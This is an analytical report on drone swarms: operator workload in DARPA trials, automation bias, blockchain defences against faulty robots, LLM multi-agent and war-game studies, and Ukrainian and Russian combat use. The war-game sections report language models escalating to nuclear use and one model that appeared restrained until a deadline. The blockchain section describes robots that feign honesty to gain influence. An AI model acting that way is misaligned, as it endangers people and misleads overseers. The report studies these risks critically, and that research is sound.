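A chest strap recorded each commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone recorded speech. Software used these recordings and readings from a noise meter to estimate the commander's total workload every five seconds on a scale of 0 to 100. It counted scores of 60 or more as overload, a threshold from earlier laboratory work.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in overload, equivalent to about half an hour out of 17 hours. (The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divides by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) The overload was concentrated in a few busy periods. On 16 November, when invited guests watched the team launch as many vehicles as it could, 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in overload.

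Group command made it easy to send vehicles out, but finding out what had happened to them was still hard work. The highest workload estimate of the exercise came while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were stuck above the launch area, and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been put out of action. The longest unbroken overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, after most of the guests had left, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

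The measurements have serious gaps. No eye tracker fitted inside the headset, so the researchers used an average from a computer model to estimate visual workload. That average could not show when a commander had too much to see, although both commanders did most of their work by looking and one rated vision as the largest part of their workload. The noise meter also failed during every shift. Stress, by contrast, may have made the workload estimates too high. The commander on 16 November reported maximum stress before the shift began, and Adams and colleagues found that stress probably raised the figures for physical effort. Both commanders rated their own workload well below the software's estimates, with an average of 33 compared with 47.

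A bigger problem is that both commanders had helped to develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours a week. Tests with two experts cannot show how an ordinary soldier would cope. Other people also helped them by watching for accidents, changing batteries and reviving disabled drones. Oregon State University, where Adams works, announced that one person could supervise the swarm without "an undue workload". *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team, which divided the human work among five roles. Its commander followed the situation but did not command the swarm directly, and an operator turned the plan into orders. An engineer did the job that had overloaded the single commander, which was watching the network and the condition of individual robots.

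In the laboratory study *From One to Many* (2024), people who controlled larger active parts of a swarm showed signs of higher mental load. Switching robots off did not fully undo their effects, because idle robots in view still seemed to change how fast time appeared to pass. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) covers two laboratory experiments in which a total of 34 people monitored simulated drones. Small changes in swarm size hardly affected their performance, but after a small decrease the work still felt as demanding as before, which the authors call "workload residue". If this carries over to combat, losing a few drones would not immediately make a commander's work feel easier.

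### Judging what the machines report

The OFFSET commanders decided where to send vehicles, when to begin the next phase and how to free vehicles that had blocked each other's way. They hardly had to identify anything, because DARPA had put up printed tags around the town, much like QR codes, that stood for hostile fighters, non-combatants, explosives or pieces of intelligence. When a vehicle read a tag, the software looked up its meaning in a table and triggered the response. A drone could miss a tag, but it was unlikely to confuse a civilian with a fighter. The tests are therefore evidence about directing a swarm's movement rather than identifying targets, as are demonstrations in which one operator directs a swarm, like the one China has shown.

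Group command lets one order move 100 drones as easily as ten, but each possible target they find still needs its own decision. Suppose 1,000 drones each report one possible target within ten minutes, and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each, the time press reports have given for some target reviews in Gaza. Keeping up would take 34 reviewers, and one person working alone would have 0.6 seconds per target. The scene can change even during a 20-second review, since a Perdix drone at its top speed of 113 kilometres an hour covers about 630 metres in that time.

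There is some evidence that a person who checks robots' work can catch mistakes. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in DARPA's underground robot trials, which allowed a single supervisor to intervene after the robots had gone in. The team first planned for very little human involvement, but at its first trial in a tunnel, the supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting objects of the wrong type or in the wrong place. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the interface. These robots were looking for objects and could wait for an answer, so the supervisor's job was easier than reviewing targets in a fast attack.

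Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an answer because it comes from a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave an identification task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the machine. Those with a little knowledge were more inclined to defer to it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on AI could therefore make operators worse at catching errors if it gives them confidence without much understanding.

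*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that people at the US Military Academy had a more accurate sense of what AI can do than the general public and were less prone to automation bias. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and argues that training can reduce the risk further. It also points out that some failures come from decisions high up in an organisation, not from the person at the screen. If headquarters allows only 0.6 seconds for each decision, for example, an operator's good judgement is of limited use.

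A swarm would probably also make operators more likely to defer to its labels. If the labels are right 99% of the time, a reviewer rarely sees a wrong one, and when one appears it may look well confirmed because so many drones share it. Researchers could test this directly by asking trained operators to review ambiguous targets under time pressure, with some errors copied across the whole swarm. We would learn far more about control over attacks from that experiment than from another measurement of how many drones one person can launch.

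### Removing faulty members

Robots in a swarm could monitor one another when people cannot monitor them all. Engineers call a robot that sends false information, through a fault or on purpose, a Byzantine robot. The roboticists Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo have proposed neutralising such robots with a token economy. Robots need tokens to take part in a joint decision. They earn tokens when their contributions pass the group's test and lose them when they don't, so a robot that keeps sending bad data eventually can't take part. The robots record their tokens on a blockchain, which they maintain jointly so that no single robot can rewrite it.

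This directly counters the unit that never updates and pulls a consensus algorithm towards its own value, but it works less well against a robot that behaves correctly at first. *Securing Federated Learning in Robot Swarms using Blockchain Technology* (2024) tested a token system on robots that train a shared AI model together. Some of the Byzantine robots were "smart", meaning they sent valid contributions to build up tokens. When there were three or more smart robots, they consistently earned more than the honest ones. With more than four, honest robots could start to lose tokens and drop out. The shared model had not visibly worsened by then, but once the smart robots held most of the tokens, they could have changed their behaviour and corrupted it together.

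A stricter approach is to expel suspected robots. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), simulated robots estimate what share of a floor's tiles are white and decide jointly which members to remove. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that runs itself by rules written into a blockchain. The simulation uses the software from *Toychain* (2024), a simple blockchain for swarm research. The simplest Byzantine robots always report that no tiles are white. Others use the removal rule against honest robots. Once the Byzantine robots had pushed the group's estimate close to zero, adding honest robots did not restore it.

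The group can also mistake an honest robot for a Byzantine one. Each robot sees only the floor around it, so honest readings differ more where the tiles are unevenly spread, and the mistake becomes more likely. Such a mistake would be dangerous in an armed swarm. In the example of the mislabelled bus, if one drone saw the bus clearly, a test based on agreement would mark that drone as faulty, and the group would remove the only member that could have prevented the attack.

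## Tests and war games with AI agents

The robots in the blockchain studies judged one another by fixed rules that an engineer could read. AI agents that run on language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, have no such rules, so researchers have to put them together and watch how they behave in groups. Other researchers give a language model command of a country in a war game and record how far it escalates the conflict.

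### Conventions that arise without instruction

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in Science Advances in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own last five games. It was told about a single partner but not about the wider group, so it had no reason to seek agreement beyond the next game.

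The groups settled on a common letter anyway. Ashery and colleagues tried four models, with every agent in a group running the same one. With three of the models, the groups reached agreement within about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, in a similar number of rounds relative to their size.

In a simpler version of the game with only Q and M, all 40 groups running Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, settled on M, even though agents with an empty memory picked each letter about half the time. The preference for M came from how agents reacted to their first few games. Agents almost always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. But after two mismatches, agents that had played M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. By the third game, 56% of choices were M, and that share grew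 with repeated play until every group settled on M.

These agents would have shown no bias if tested individually before they had played any games. The strength of the effect varied between models. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose M in 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

Ashery and colleagues then took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added committed agents, which always played the other one. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the whole group.

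| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that groups running Llama-3.1-70B abandoned Q without any outside push. Similar experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25%. Most of these groups were harder to take over than a consensus algorithm, which a single unit with a fixed value can control. But a single stubborn member swayed one group of 48, and nothing in the behaviour of that group's individual agents would have warned an operator. The percentages are rough because each rests on ten runs, or three for Llama-3-70B, whose agents also had a shorter memory.

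The bigger limit is that no letter was right or wrong. The rules rewarded agents for matching each other, so it made sense to conform. A drone's label for a vehicle can be wrong, and this game can't show whether a drone would give up a correct label because its neighbours sent a different one.

### Coordinating or merely acting alike

Agents that all do the same thing may look coordinated when they are not. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a task in which identical behaviour fails. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't exchange messages and don't know how many agents there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is 10 short and every agent adds 5, it becomes 40 too high. If every agent then subtracts 5, it is 10 short again, and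 this can repeat indefinitely. To succeed, some agents have to keep their numbers the same while others change theirs.

In 7,150 preliminary games with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each additional agent in a group cut the odds of success by about 8%. The odds were nearly two-thirds lower for the largest groups (15 agents) than for the smallest (3).

Riedl then ran 600 games with groups of ten, 200 for each of three sets of instructions. The first set gave only the rules. The second also gave each agent a persona with a name, a job and a personality. The third added a request to think about what the other agents might do. Riedl measured synergy, the information about the next round that the agents' guesses give together but not individually. To check whether high scores reflected coordination, Riedl scrambled the records, for example by shifting each agent's guesses in time so that each agent kept its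 own pattern but no longer lined up with the others. If the scrambled records score as high as the real ones, the agents were not coordinating.

Groups showed some synergy under all three sets of instructions, but the evidence from individual games is weak. On one of the main measures, only about 3.5% of games were statistically significant, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the finding depends on pooling hundreds of games. The instructions differed more clearly in how well three agents' guesses predicted the whole group's next error. The guesses predicted almost nothing under the first two sets, but clearly more than nothing when agents had to think about the others. Those agents also settled into more distinct roles. But groups did not differ significantly across the three sets of instructions in how often they hit the target. Synergy helped only in groups whose members were also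 aligned on the common goal.

The small model Llama-3.1-8B mostly stayed stuck in the oscillation. Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, sometimes never answered because it kept trying to reconcile its own search strategy with the group's confusing feedback.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses Riedl's experiment to argue that nobody should call a group more than the sum of its parts without a test of this kind. The same standard would be useful for drone demonstrations, because viewers can't tell from video alone whether the drones are coordinating with each other or were only launched together.

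### Coordination with only a local view

*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents SwarmBench, a test with conditions closer to those of a swarm. Riedl's agents all received the same feedback about the group, but each agent in SwarmBench sees only the 5 by 5 block of squares around it on a grid. It can send a short anonymous message to others in view, which arrives one round later, and it remembers its last five rounds. The five tasks are to surround a faster prey, switch all lights on and then off together, carry food to a nest, arrange the group into a given shape, and push a heavy block out of an exit.

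Thirteen models attempted each task five times. No model was best at every task, and only two, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored any points on the heavy-block task. Some agents formed a cluster and exchanged messages but never passed anything useful to the rest. Others crowded around the food until none of them could reach it, or lost track of the nest once it dropped out of their five-round memory.

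Ruan and colleagues also compared groups of 8, 12 and 16 agents. The larger groups were better at pushing a block but worse at collecting food, because the agents got in one another's way. Groups of 12 did best at pursuit and worst at the light-switching task. Results at one group size are therefore a poor guide to another, especially when the sizes are as far apart as 16 and 1,000.

In several tasks, the messages an agent had received predicted its next move better than what it could see. But the content of messages was only weakly related to whether the group succeeded, which suggests that the agents gave a lot of weight to information that helped them little. This would be dangerous in a swarm with a shared surveillance picture if one unit circulated a false label.

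These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their low scores are weak evidence of what newer ones can do. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a separate test, also called *SwarmBench*, to examine models that direct a group of agents from the centre. They still found substantial differences in accuracy, cost and the quality of the direction.

### Conformity and copies of one model

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways a group of agents can fail even when one organisation controls all of them. Two of these can lead all the agents to make the same mistake. Under conformity bias, agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them independently. Monoculture collapse happens when agents built on similar models share a weakness and meet an input that exposes it.

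Agents can all make the same error because they share a model or because they conform to one another, and the results look identical from outside. Copies of one model can all mistake a bus for a troop carrier without exchanging messages. Conformity requires messages, and it can mislead agents that would have been right on their own. A tester can separate the two causes by asking each agent for its answer in isolation, then asking again after it has seen the others' answers. Errors that coincide in the first round come from the shared model, and errors that coincide only in the second come from conformity.

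Shared weaknesses and copying also need different remedies. Using models from different makers should reduce shared weaknesses but will not stop agents from copying each other. Making each agent commit to an answer before it sees the others' answers prevents copying but does nothing about a flaw they all share. A swarm would need both remedies, and the second would slow it down, because no unit could act on a neighbour's report until it had looked for itself.

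The naming game doesn't show which problem is worse, because every agent in a group ran the same model. Ashery and colleagues list mixed populations as future work. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. In guidance written for businesses, not armed forces, they recommend testing in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing the possible harm.

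### Speed and unintended escalation

The agents described so far have shared a goal, but war games test what happens when machines face an opponent. Escalation is inadvertent when one side deliberately takes a step without realising that the other will see it as a serious provocation.

RAND, an American research institute, ran a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). Human players commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems, and decided how much autonomy to give those systems as a conventional conflict went on. They gave the systems more control to signal to the other side that they would not easily back down.

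The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Making it harder for a side to hold back makes its threats more credible, but it also removes the pause in which someone might notice a misunderstanding. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. If a commander pulls back a few drones to show restraint, the opponent's software may classify the move only as an opportunity to attack.

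The evidence is limited because it comes from one game, in a report RAND calls exploratory. The game shows that informed players can escalate in this way without meaning to, but not how often they would.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* is more sceptical of "flash wars", conflicts that machines start or widen before people can step in. It argues that human decisions remain central to managing a crisis. That is reassuring about decisions governments take over days, such as whether to mobilise, but less so about two swarms that meet over a disputed border, where the first exchange of fire could be over before anyone in either capital hears of it.

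### Language models as national leaders

People made the strategic choices in RAND's game, but later studies gave those choices to language models. Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflict scenarios. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes in how the scenario was framed had a large effect on the models.

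In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a longer contest in which Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each led a nuclear-armed superpower in a crisis. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

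Payne also simulated accidents by having the program occasionally replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side whose choice was replaced knew about the accident, and to the opponent the attack looked deliberate. A drone that strikes a mislabelled target would create the same problem, because the people it attacks can't see the labelling error.

No model chose accommodation or withdrawal in any of the 329 turns. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and conflicts sped up when each side found the other's threats credible. The taboo against nuclear weapons did not prevent nuclear escalation, although full strategic attacks were rare. Eighteen of the 21 games ended in a knockout.

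Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a time limit and won six of the eight with one. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games without a limit but only two of six with one. Payne describes one model, evidently GPT-5.2, that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat at a deadline. These are far too few games to rank the models, but they show that a model can look restrained in a test without a deadline and behave quite differently when time is short, which is when a military would most want to rely on it.

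### Where the escalation comes from

Critics doubt that we can learn much about real wars from such games. An article in War on the Rocks argues that models playing war games produce data about models, not about the human behaviour that drives conflict. It criticises both readers who take Payne's results as proof that AI will make wars escalate and those who hope for cheap automated war games. Payne largely agrees, and presents the work as a study of machine psychology that needs checking against known patterns of human reasoning.

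This objection is decisive if the aim is to predict what a president would do, but weaker if the aim is to predict what an AI system would do with authority over weapons, because that requires data about models.

A harder problem for that second use is that nobody knows why the models escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game with AI players in which two nuclear-armed countries had a long-standing border dispute, and they call for research into the cause. The models may have learned to escalate from histories and thrillers in which crises usually get worse, because crises that end quietly are less interesting to read about. The games themselves may also encourage players to escalate.

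Payne's design gives some support to the second explanation. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so making concessions probably meant losing. The built-in accidents could only make things worse. The reversal under deadlines shows how much one feature of the set-up can change the results. But design can't be the whole explanation, because the experts in *Human vs. Machine* faced the same kind of crisis as the models and were less aggressive.

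Researchers could narrow down the cause of escalation by playing one scenario many times and changing only the scoring, the list of options or the direction of accidents each time. If escalation disappears when a negotiated settlement earns as much as a victory, the scoring was responsible; otherwise, the models are more likely the cause. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) at least covers a wider range of situations, testing frontier models on arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation.

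### From text agents to drones

Unlike most drones, language-model agents write text as they decide. Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words, or roughly 1,200 per side in each turn. A drone in its final approach has no time for that, so language models are more likely to plan a swarm's mission or divide up its targets than to steer the last stretch of an attack. The experiments are most relevant to those slower decisions.

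None of these studies tests machine speed and machine judgement together. RAND's game had fast machines, but people set their limits. Payne's models made the decisions themselves, but each round waited until both sides had chosen, and the deadlines limited time within the story, not the time the models had to think. An armed swarm facing another swarm would combine the two, because its software would choose a response and carry it out before a person could read the reasoning. Adding the effects from separate studies would be a guess, since a fast system might escalate less if its choices were narrow, or much more if each side's software reacted to the other's.

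Another gap is that the careful tests of coordination described here used small groups, with at most 200 agents for naming, 15 for guessing and 16 on the grid. Much larger groups can be run, since Ruan and colleagues cite a simulation of social interaction among one million agents. Performance got worse as groups grew in Riedl's task and in food collection, but size made little difference in the naming game. The effect of size depended on whether agents had to do the same thing or different things. A swarm has to do both, because its units must agree on what the targets are and then divide them among themselves. Sharing one model makes it easy for the units to agree, whether or not they are right, but harder for them to divide the work.

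## Drone swarms observed in war and in military trials

Armed swarms already exist, but they are small. No published figure for drones that coordinated with one another in combat exceeds eight. Most of the evidence on Ukrainian systems comes from their makers and users, several of whom spoke to the Wall Street Journal for an article that To Vima reprinted as *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*. The evidence on Russia's V2U attack drone comes mainly from Ukrainians who have taken wrecks apart. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) covers their early findings, and Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) covers the later versions.

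| System | Number of drones | How they coordinate | Who picks the target | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarmer (Ukraine) | Usually 3, up to 8; 25 in tests | Radio messages | An operator sets the target or the zone; the drones settle which one strikes and when | The maker and an unnamed Ukrainian officer, in To Vima |
| Pasika (Ukraine) | Not published | Radio messages | An operator | The maker and one operator, in The Straits Times |
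| V2U (Russia) | 2 to about 7 | By sight, using coloured wings | Software, according to Ukrainian intelligence | Ukrainian experts, in Long War Journal and Bondar |
| Israeli swarm in Gaza, 2021 | Not published | Unknown | Not stated | Israeli military officials, in To Vima |
| Nemyx (US trial, January 2026) | Several | Radio messages | An operator | A Pentagon video and the maker, in The Straits Times |

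### Ukraine's small swarms

A common mission with Swarmer's software sends one reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs against a Russian trench. The reconnaissance drone maps a route, and the bombers decide between them which one drops its bombs and when. If one drone runs out of battery, the others adjust. A Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times. Ukrainian forces first used it about a year before he spoke, to lay mines, and later used it against soldiers, equipment and infrastructure.

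The Straits Times describes such a group as having a single operator, but the officer counted three people: a planner, an operator and a navigator. The same mission would take nine people without the software. That is a large reduction for an army short of soldiers, but it still means one person per drone, whereas one commander directed about a hundred robots in the OFFSET exercises.

It is less clear who picks the target. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said, "You set the target and the drones do the rest", and the company says a human ultimately decides whether to fire. According to The Straits Times, the operator finds the target with the scout drone and the bombers then engage it. The officer described an operator who gives the drones a zone to search and a command to engage when they spot an enemy position. If the operator gives that command before anyone has seen the position,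 the operator has approved an area, and the software determines what in that area counts as the enemy. The same mission would then be out of the loop at target selection, the most important step, even though a person had ordered the attack.

Kupriienko has a product to sell, and nobody outside the Ukrainian forces has confirmed the officer's figures. But the officer also said that the drones at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. People who only want to advertise a system rarely volunteer such a failure, which makes the rest of the account somewhat more believable.

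Even so, these missions are a tiny part of a war in which Ukraine built more than 1.5 million drones in one year. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* finds that neither side has used swarms on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. Robert Tollast, who wrote it, also told the Wall Street Journal that Swarmer's missions fall short of a full swarm, so the two judgements are not independent. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor notes that specialist outlets describe the extent of use differently, with some mentioning only tests or isolated cases.

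With Pasika, a person more clearly chooses the target, because the drones wait for an operator's order. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard says Pasika has stopped massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast for individually flown drones. In The Straits Times's account, neither he nor the maker, Sine Engineering, gives the number of drones.

Some much bigger attacks resemble swarms, but the reports don't show that the drones coordinated with each other. In March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes by 300 to 400 drones along a narrow stretch of front. The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role, but the description would fit equally well if each drone had its own pilot. In Operation Spiderweb in 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian strategic bombers with 117 partly autonomous drones. RUSI calls this "swarm-like", but it was a salvo unless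 the drones exchanged information, and RUSI mentions only autopilots and machine vision, which let each drone fly and aim by itself.

### Russia's V2U

Russia's first known combat use of the V2U, a small propeller-driven drone, was in February 2025 in the Sumy region. By mid-May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, estimated that Russia was using up to 30 to 50 a day. Ukraine's military intelligence considers the drone's key feature to be its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Beskrestnov has also claimed that V2Us form swarms, but Long War Journal notes that the agency did not address whether they do.

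V2Us appear to coordinate by sight. Each has wings of a distinct colour, and Beskrestnov says the colours help the drones recognise one another and stay in formation. According to The Straits Times, the colours also set an order of attack. For example, a red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next, but if the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red one's target. Photographs show the painted wings, but the order of attack is less certain because The Straits Times names no source for it, and Bondar refers only to visual markings used for "swarm-like coordination".

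In this arrangement, a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may take that drone's target, causing each drone behind it to move up one target too. If smoke hides the red drone from the orange one, for example, the first target may get two drones and the last none. Each drone relies on only one other, so it has no other signals to weigh against a wrong one, unlike a well-connected unit in Watts's model.

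In May 2025, according to Beskrestnov, seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region. They apparently picked out a cluster of vehicles near a parcel company's building and people at a nearby market, then formed a circle before diving. This is the closest real parallel to the hypothetical case of a drone that labels a bus as a troop carrier. Long War Journal suggests that the software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or that its makers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as targets because soldiers on both sides often drive them.

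A third possibility is that a human operator chose the market. V2Us of that period carried a mobile network modem that let an operator fly them manually. Beskrestnov inferred the drones' reasoning from their behavior, which a human decision could also have produced.

That explanation does not fit later versions. Bondar reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, while those recovered in October and November had no modem or other communication link. Nobody could have steered them after launch. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The evidence that the later drones had no link is good, since anyone with a wreck can check, but the evidence on how well the software chooses targets is weaker. Most of the information reaches the public through Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

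### Claims that are harder to check

Russian industry has advertised much more than this. In 2021, the drone company Kronshtadt presented a large combat drone that was supposed to command up to ten small ones, which would swap tasks and replace a lost leader in flight. Two years later, it announced work with another manufacturer on swarm-control software, which Bondar takes as a sign that Kronshtadt's own efforts had failed. Bondar found no verifiable evidence that Russia had fielded the system, and Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm its use either. This lack of evidence is fairly informative because Russia has been willing to send half-finished weapons to the front, where Ukrainians collect the remains.

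An unnamed source in Russia's defence industry told the state news agency TASS that Russian forces had tested AI for swarms in combat, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. In RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026), the Ukrainian expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi says that Russian drones now pass information to one another in flight and change their routes in response. If he is right, shooting down the first drones in a group would give the others data on where the defences are. Footage of a drone turning could not support his claim, because a programmed turn looks the same as one made in response to new information, but recovered radios could.

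In 2021, Israeli military officials told Israeli media that they had used a swarm of small drones in Gaza to locate, identify and attack militants. The Straits Times calls it the first combat drone swarm but says it is unclear how the drones communicated. It is also among the least documented swarms. The Israeli military seems not to have discussed swarming since, and it declined to comment to the Wall Street Journal. Some experts suspect that the technology ran into trouble, but secrecy would explain the silence equally well.

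Larger swarms have been reported in trials. Chinese state media have reported 200 drones under one operator. The Pentagon has set up a contest for software to control swarms, and the American company Scout AI has demonstrated a strike in which a large AI model delegated the work to smaller ones. Scout AI's design is the closest of these to the groups of language-model agents that researchers have tested. Its weakness is that a mistake in the large model's order would reach every smaller model at once. All these are showcases by a state or a seller, and people arranged the targets beforehand. RUSI adds that scenarios of massed Chinese drones over Taiwan are sometimes based on pre-programmed light shows.

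Britain's Defence Investment Plan promises to "deliver operational impact through AI-enabled swarms". Tollast argues that today's systems are better described as one operator with many platforms. For example, one person or a small team could use a planning app to send tens of fixed-wing drones on a long-range strike. He thinks Britain should buy such systems without waiting for drones that reason collectively. He notes that one person can now control 100 drones, whereas a 2007 study predicted a limit of five. These systems would be a modest step in autonomy if people still chose the targets and routes. But the plan's wording covers both a tool for planning a salvo and a group of drones that reacts on its own, which would need very different safeguards.

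### Jamming and loss of links

A jammer drowns out a radio signal with noise. It can disrupt both the link between a swarm and its operator and the links among the drones. The links among the drones are usually harder to jam, because the drones fly close together and receive one another's signals strongly. Armies want swarms partly because drones that can settle details among themselves depend less on the longer link to their operator.

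Designers still have to decide in advance what a drone does when that long link fails. Turning back is safest for bystanders, and RUSI says it would not be technically hard to make a salvo return to its operator when it meets electronic interference. But an enemy could then defeat the whole salvo with a jammer, so an army at war will be reluctant to choose this option.

Some drones that lose contact with their operator carry on towards a target the operator has already chosen. In Salon, Amy McAuliffe, a weapons expert at the University of Notre Dame, describes a case from November 2025 in which a Ukrainian drone lost contact and then struck what was probably a Russian tank. The operator had selected the tank, and software flew the last stretch. Russia's mass-produced Molniya drones work in a similar way. The operator locks on to a target, and the software follows whatever stands out against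 the background at that spot, without identifying it. A person still chooses the target, but after contact is lost they can't change that choice, even if a child runs up to it.

The later V2U has no radio link, so jamming can't disrupt its control or guidance, and the drone itself chooses the target. Each of these solutions gives up some human control to gain some resistance to jamming. An army that keeps losing drones to jammers and fixing the problem can end up with machines that choose targets, even if nobody wanted that.

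Drones can overload the links among them with their own messages, even without jamming. If each drone exchanges data with every other, three drones form 3 pairs, 25 form 300, and 1,000 form nearly half a million. Swarmer's early network was overloaded by very small groups, and some Ukrainian analysts think that mature swarms of even tens of drones are two or three years away, mostly because the networks that connect them are hard to scale up. An overloaded network also delivers messages late, which brings a group that uses a consensus algorithm closer to its delay limit.

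A swarm can therefore fail because its members are linked too tightly or because they are cut off, and the usual fixes for one problem worsen the other. Engineers can reduce traffic by having each drone exchange data with fewer neighbours, but a jammer then needs to break fewer links to split the group. If the two halves can't communicate, they may send drones at the same vehicle, or one half may keep attacking a target that the other has already recorded as destroyed. Adding links would make the swarm harder to split, but it would also spread a false label faster.

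A split swarm is also hard to recall. If a column of refugees enters the search area after launch, an order to stop reaches only the drones still in contact with the commander. Drones like the later V2U have no receiver, so they could not get the order even in clear weather without jamming. According to McAuliffe, Russia's stated idea of human control stresses the ability to alter or deactivate a weapon and to limit the kinds of target it may engage. People cannot alter or deactivate a drone without a receiver after launch, so they can only set limits beforehand.

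### Deaths attributed to autonomous drones

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times investigated the attack in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), relying heavily on Ukrainian officials and experts. Later reports in other outlets, including The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), retell this story and are not separate investigations.

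According to those experts, people chose the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there. People had also trained its software to recognise certain objects, such as propane tanks. Once the drone was near, the software was to choose the exact object to hit, most likely a propane tank, but the drone crashed into a wall before it reached the station. So neither the software nor the operators picked out the three people who died, although anyone who sends explosives to a petrol station in a city can expect to kill people there.

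Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) sets out the evidence for autonomy. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Drones from these attacks carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also carried a small commercial computer made by Nvidia, the American chip company. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that they say lists the kinds of object the drone was meant to attack.

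The code is the most important evidence here. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that a missing antenna does not prove that a drone chose its own target, because it could have been following a fixed route. The journalists saw two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from their photographs that the computers were its product, which supports the claim about the hardware. Nobody outside Ukraine's investigation appears to have checked the code.

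How autonomous the weapon was depends on whether the target was the petrol station, which a person selected, leaving the software only to refine the aim, or a particular tank, which the software selected. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects", and McAuliffe considers it less autonomous than the V2U. But it was more autonomous than the ordinary Molniya, whose operator locks on to the specific object. If the tests succeed, the change could spread fast, because the Molniya is cheap and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025 alone.

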